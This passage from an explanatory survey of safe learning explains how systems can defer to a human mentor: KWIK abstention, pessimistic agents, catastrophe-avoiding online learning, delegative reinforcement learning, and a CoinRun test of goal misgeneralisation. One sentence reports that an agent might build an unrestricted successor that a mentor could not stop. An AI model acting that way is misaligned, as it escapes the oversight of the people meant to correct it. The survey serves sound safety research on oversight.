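The direct remedy is to choose some actions by lottery and record the probabilities. This sets a minimum propensity, and hidden causes no longer affect which treatment the patients in the lottery receive. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) recommends a minimum probability of this kind for a program that decides which actions an AI system may carry out and learns only from the actions it allows. According to the paper, adding randomness to the scores is not enough if options below a cut-off still have no chance of being chosen.

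In the confounded example, the hospital could randomly assign 400 patients, half to each treatment. About 65% of the 200 who receive B would recover, and Hoeffding's upper bound on B's recovery rate would be 74%. Because this is below the doctors' 77.5%, it would be enough to show that B should not go to everyone. The average recovery rate in the trial would be 67.5%, so about 40 fewer of its patients would recover than under the doctors' care. Giving B to all of the next 20,000 patients would lead to about 2,500 fewer recoveries. But doctors who expect B to harm a severe patient may be unwilling to take part. If they withdraw the severe cases from the trial, the observed recovery rate for B would return to 85%, and B would again appear better than the doctors' care.

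Qiao and colleagues measured the cost of a minimum propensity in a simulation with ten actions:

| Minimum propensity | Coverage error | Effective records of the rarest action | Average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.6 points | 40 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 9.9 points | 222 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 2.0 points | 1,062 | 0.91 |

The error in the last row is about a tenth of that in the first, but the cost is 23 times as high. If uniformly random choices are used to give each of ten actions a minimum probability of 5%, half of all decisions will be random, which few hospitals would accept.

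Audits take time instead. For tasks with a checkable answer, such as reading X-rays, a specialist can review a random sample of the cases the system kept. The hospital can then bound the error rate as it would for a certified threshold, and the number of reviews it needs doesn't grow with the number of cases the system keeps. For treatments, the same audit shows only what the doctor would have prescribed, not how the patient would have responded. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest, whose treatment determines whether anyone can observe their recovery. It uses experts' guesses for the missing outcomes and evaluates the model on these cases separately because the guesses are imperfect.

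The same paper mentions a less demanding approach, proposed by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, that uses differences between decision-makers. If some doctors prescribe B more readily than others, their records include outcomes that the others' records lack. The comparison is fair only if similar patients reach both kinds of doctor, and the approach can't help with patients to whom no doctor gives B.

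## Deferring to a mentor without assuming independent data

A mentor is a person or trusted program, such as a doctor, that chooses the action whenever the system asks. A system that can ask a mentor while it runs gets an answer for the case it is unsure about and can use that answer in later cases. This allows guarantees for cases that arrive in any order, even if each depends on the ones before.

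### Accurate answers or "I don't know"

Lihong Li and colleagues introduced "knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK, in 2008. For each case, the system must either give an answer accurate to within $\varepsilon$ or output "I don't know", in which case it learns the true answer. The probability that all its answers are accurate must be at least $1-\delta$. According to *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015), the number of "I don't know" outputs may grow only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the dimension of the hypothesis class.

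A simple algorithm shows why learning when to defer doesn't require independent data. Suppose one of $N$ hypotheses is true and outcomes are deterministic. The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all agree on a new case, it gives their common answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know" and sees the true answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis. So it abstains at most $N-1$ times, regardless of how the cases are ordered or depend on each other. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) extends the idea to random outcomes. It bounds the total error of a Bayesian predictor on sequences that need not be i.i.d., and uses this bound to get KWIK guarantees that match the best known ones.

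But $N$ can be enormous. Suppose a drug is dangerous for only one combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient. There are about a million combinations, and in the worst case the system abstains on all but one of them. A system that may make mistakes could answer "safe" until it met the dangerous combination, and would be wrong only once. KWIK forbids that one mistake because it may kill a patient. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the case where an error has infinite cost and abstaining has finite cost, and mentions a relaxed version by Sayedi and colleagues that allows a fixed number of errors.

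KWIK also assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses. According to *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021), Szita and Szepesvári weakened this assumption for numerical predictions, requiring only that some hypothesis be within a known distance of the truth.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply similar caution to a system that acts. Their agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. It gives each model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

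1. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until their weights add up to more than $\beta$, say 95%.
2. Find the policy with the highest value in the worst of these models.
3. Draw one world-model at random according to the weights, and one model of the mentor in the same way, and compute the value of that mentor's policy in that world.
4. Defer if this value exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

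Suppose four models have weights of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, so the first three together exceed 95%. In these three, treatment B has recovery rates of 85%, 80% and 40%, and treatment A has rates of 70%, 70% and 68%. The agent prefers A because its worst rate is 68%, compared with 40% for B, even though B is better in the two models that hold 90% of the weight. If the agent then draws the first model and a mentor who would give B, the mentor's value is 0.17 higher than its own. It defers if this gap exceeds a random amount. If that amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, which Cohen and Hutter give as an example, the probability of deferring is 8.5%. This rule gives the agent a way to find out about B, which an offline pessimism penalty does not.

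Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent ends up outperforming the mentor by choosing heads more than half the time.

Their safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, but a program with limited time and memory must be able to recognise it. For each such event, the list of models contains a copy of the true world in which rewards drop to zero forever once $E$ happens. Until then, this copy fits the data exactly as well as the true world, so no amount of experience can rule it out. As long as the copy is among the models the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst-case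 value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. With $w_E$ for the copy's prior weight, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If $w_E$ is one in 100,000, a failure probability of 5% requires a $\beta$ of 99.99995%. The agent then has to consider extremely improbable models. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period, which would raise the weight of the true world before the agent takes over.

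Neither result requires independent data or recurring situations, but both assume that the true world is on the list. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every computable world, though nobody can carry out the resulting calculation. They also don't say how quickly the agent improves.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, derive rates with a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After many good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value falls to $-1$ or below, and also at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentor's choices. With a large enough $L$, the agent never triggers a given event before a mentor does, but the $L$ required doubles with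 each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event.

Their theorem shows that the agent keeps up with the best mentor on all but a vanishing share of steps, but the agent takes a long time to become independent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the random takeovers alone would still give the mentor nearly a fifth of the decisions after a million steps, and this share would fall to 1% only after about 70 billion. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it avoids unprecedented successes as well as disasters. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, and that a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop it.

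### When the chances of avoiding disaster multiply

A system that avoids disaster with probability 99.9% in each decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply payoffs instead of adding them. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the chance that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x_t$, given that none has happened yet. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the system's:

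$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The system never observes these probabilities and learns only which action the mentor chooses when it asks. The goal is for total regret to approach zero as the number of decisions $T$ grows, while the share of decisions on which the system asks also approaches zero.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the system almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

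Suppose there are a million decisions, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and the risk that a wrong action causes catastrophe rises to at most 1 in 20,000 in the middle of a section. The system has answers for at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 wrong decisions, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor always avoids it. The situations in this proof are i.i.d., and the result holds even if the system knows them all in advance, so independent data would not solve the problem.

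Both regret and the rate of asking can approach zero under two further conditions. One is what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation: the mentor's action in one situation must be almost as good in a similar one. In symbols,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The other condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. How simple the class must be depends on how the situations are chosen. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the situations are "smooth", meaning that an adversary picks a distribution that is not too concentrated and each situation is drawn from it at random. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions. For example, the class of rules that treat every patient above some age has a VC dimension of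 1, because no such rule treats the younger of two patients and not the older. But if ages can be arbitrarily precise, an adversary who picks each patient directly can force endless mistakes by always choosing an age between the oldest patient known to need no treatment and the youngest known to need it. With fully adversarial situations, the class therefore needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes that any sequence can force.

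In both cases, each situation may depend on everything that came before, but smoothness excludes some kinds of dependence. If the same patient returns ten times with a nearly unchanged file, the next situation is almost predictable, so its distribution is highly concentrated and the bound gets much worse.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the class, or in an approximation of it, and usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It queries the mentor at random times and uses the answers to update the weights. It also queries the mentor whenever the proposed action is unfamiliar, meaning the mentor has not chosen it in any sufficiently similar situation. The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the queries about unfamiliar actions limit how dangerous each mistake can be.

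### Traps and irreversible steps

In sequences of decisions, a mistake can also be irreversible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions and two possible worlds. In the first world, one action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a state where all rewards are zero forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. A system that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely learn the right action by trial and error.

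Kosoy's solution is to let the system delegate a step to an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The system has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It draws one at random according to their current probabilities, plans for it, and checks the planned action against all the hypotheses it hasn't yet discarded. If the advisor might choose that action under every remaining hypothesis, the system takes it, because the advisor never enters traps and the action is therefore safe under all of them. Otherwise the system delegates.

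The advisor can be far from optimal. If all the available drugs are safe but some work better, an advisor who picks one at random is good enough for the system to approach the best possible result. If the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, Kosoy's bound on the average loss per step falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. But having 100 times as many hypotheses makes the bound on the loss roughly 1,000 times as large. The theorem also applies only to finite numbers of states and actions.

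*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states and compares the system with a mentor who starts from the same state but then acts separately, so a system that falls into a trap the mentor avoids loses reward at every later step. The paper shows that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, because it probably stays in the kinds of states the mentor would reach. For example, a total regret of 1% over 10,000 steps means losing at most about 100 of a possible 10,000 units of reward.

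Both the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the system asks shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in which situations differ. Without constants and logarithms, this means:

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps on which the system asks | Increase in $T$ needed to halve this share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
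| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

A patient's file has far more than ten dimensions, so a hospital's system would ask its mentor about nearly every patient. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when $n$ is large, the rates are barely better than asking every time.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

The theorems about similar situations assume that the system can recognise an unfamiliar one. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a trained agent can do this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but somewhere else during testing. An agent trained this way learns to run to the right and ignores the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

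When the agent asked for help, a second agent trained on the test levels chose its next action. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking. Five methods had the agent ask when its action probabilities suggested uncertainty. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely asked when it passed the coin.

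Two other methods used an anomaly detector called Deep-SVDD, which fits the smallest possible sphere around the training data and flags observations far from its centre. One applied it to the raw image and barely beat the five methods based on action probabilities. The other applied it to the agent's internal representation of the image and did clearly better, but only about as well as asking for help at random times. Random asking also did significantly better than the methods based on action probabilities. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking helped by bringing in the expert early in the level, before the agent had made its mistake.

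To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than all the other methods, and better than the expert playing alone. The one that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin, since its position never mattered for reward in training. An uncertainty score computed from that representation cannot react to changes the representation leaves out.

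This test was favourable in some ways, because the expert was a program that was always available and the agent was not penalised for asking. But the agent learned nothing from the help and got it for only one step at a time. The algorithms with guarantees do learn from each answer, so the results are better evidence of how hard it is to detect unfamiliar situations than of how well those algorithms work.

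### What replaces independence

All these methods need a competent mentor or, in KWIK, someone who supplies the true answer. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they are only as good as the mentor. Even a doctor who avoids disaster in 99.99% of decisions has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making 100,000 decisions without one. With that doctor as the mentor, a system that is certain to cause a disaster would have almost no regret. The mentor must also answer before the system acts, which is a problem if the unfamiliar case is an emergency at night.

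In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a system that has no mentor to ask. It can either act, with losses that may be arbitrarily large, or abstain, which earns zero and teaches it nothing. They assume that acting is beneficial in the most familiar situation and that the reward for acting changes gradually with distance from that situation. The system can then learn by acting only in situations that are familiar enough, but without a mentor, the guarantee again requires i.i.d. situations. If every situation is far from the most familiar one, no algorithm can do well, because it can't safely test whether acting is worthwhile.

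A mentor doesn't remove the problem of confounding either. Suppose again that doctors give B to mild cases and A to severe ones, and that the file doesn't show severity. The system asks about a mild case and learns that the doctor chooses B. The next patient has an identical file but a severe case. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm measures a distance of zero and may give B without asking, although A would be better for this patient. Local generalisation fails here because the doctor's choice doesn't depend only on the file. Asking still protects the patients the system asks about, since the doctor can see them. An offline system whose log held many good results for B would not defer on either patient.

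Similarity can also fail when the file is complete. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray, which usually have similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a measure that treats size as an ordinary number will wrongly count the two as similar. Their algorithm works without being given $L$ or a full description of what matters, but it needs correct distances to earlier cases. They compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The CoinRun agent's representation would not meet the requirement, because two levels that differ only in the coin's position could look the same in it.

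A class of models or policies fails if it doesn't contain the true one. If none of Cohen and Hutter's world-models allowed for a dangerous interaction between two drugs, even the most pessimistic one would underestimate the danger, and the agent might never defer. A larger class makes this less likely but requires more computation or more questions to the mentor. Plaut and colleagues don't use world-models, but they still need a class that contains the mentor's policy. For example, a class of policies based only on age limits doesn't contain the policy of a doctor who also considers kidney function.

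If a system learns only from a log, the hospital can compute a bound before any patient is at risk and reject the system if the bound is too low. With a mentor, the system learns on real patients, and the bounds contain unspecified constants, so the hospital can't calculate in advance how many questions it will have to answer. But the system doesn't need propensities, and Plaut and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need recorded outcomes either.

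A system can combine offline data with questions to a mentor. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of offline data would remove the need to ask about every kind of situation, and could greatly improve their bounds. Their algorithm can use a record of what a doctor did in a given situation as a question the mentor has already answered. This works only if the doctors who produced the log followed the same fixed policy as the mentor. If they changed their prescriptions as results came in, the log contains answers that the mentor would no longer give, and the system would treat those situations as familiar and not ask.
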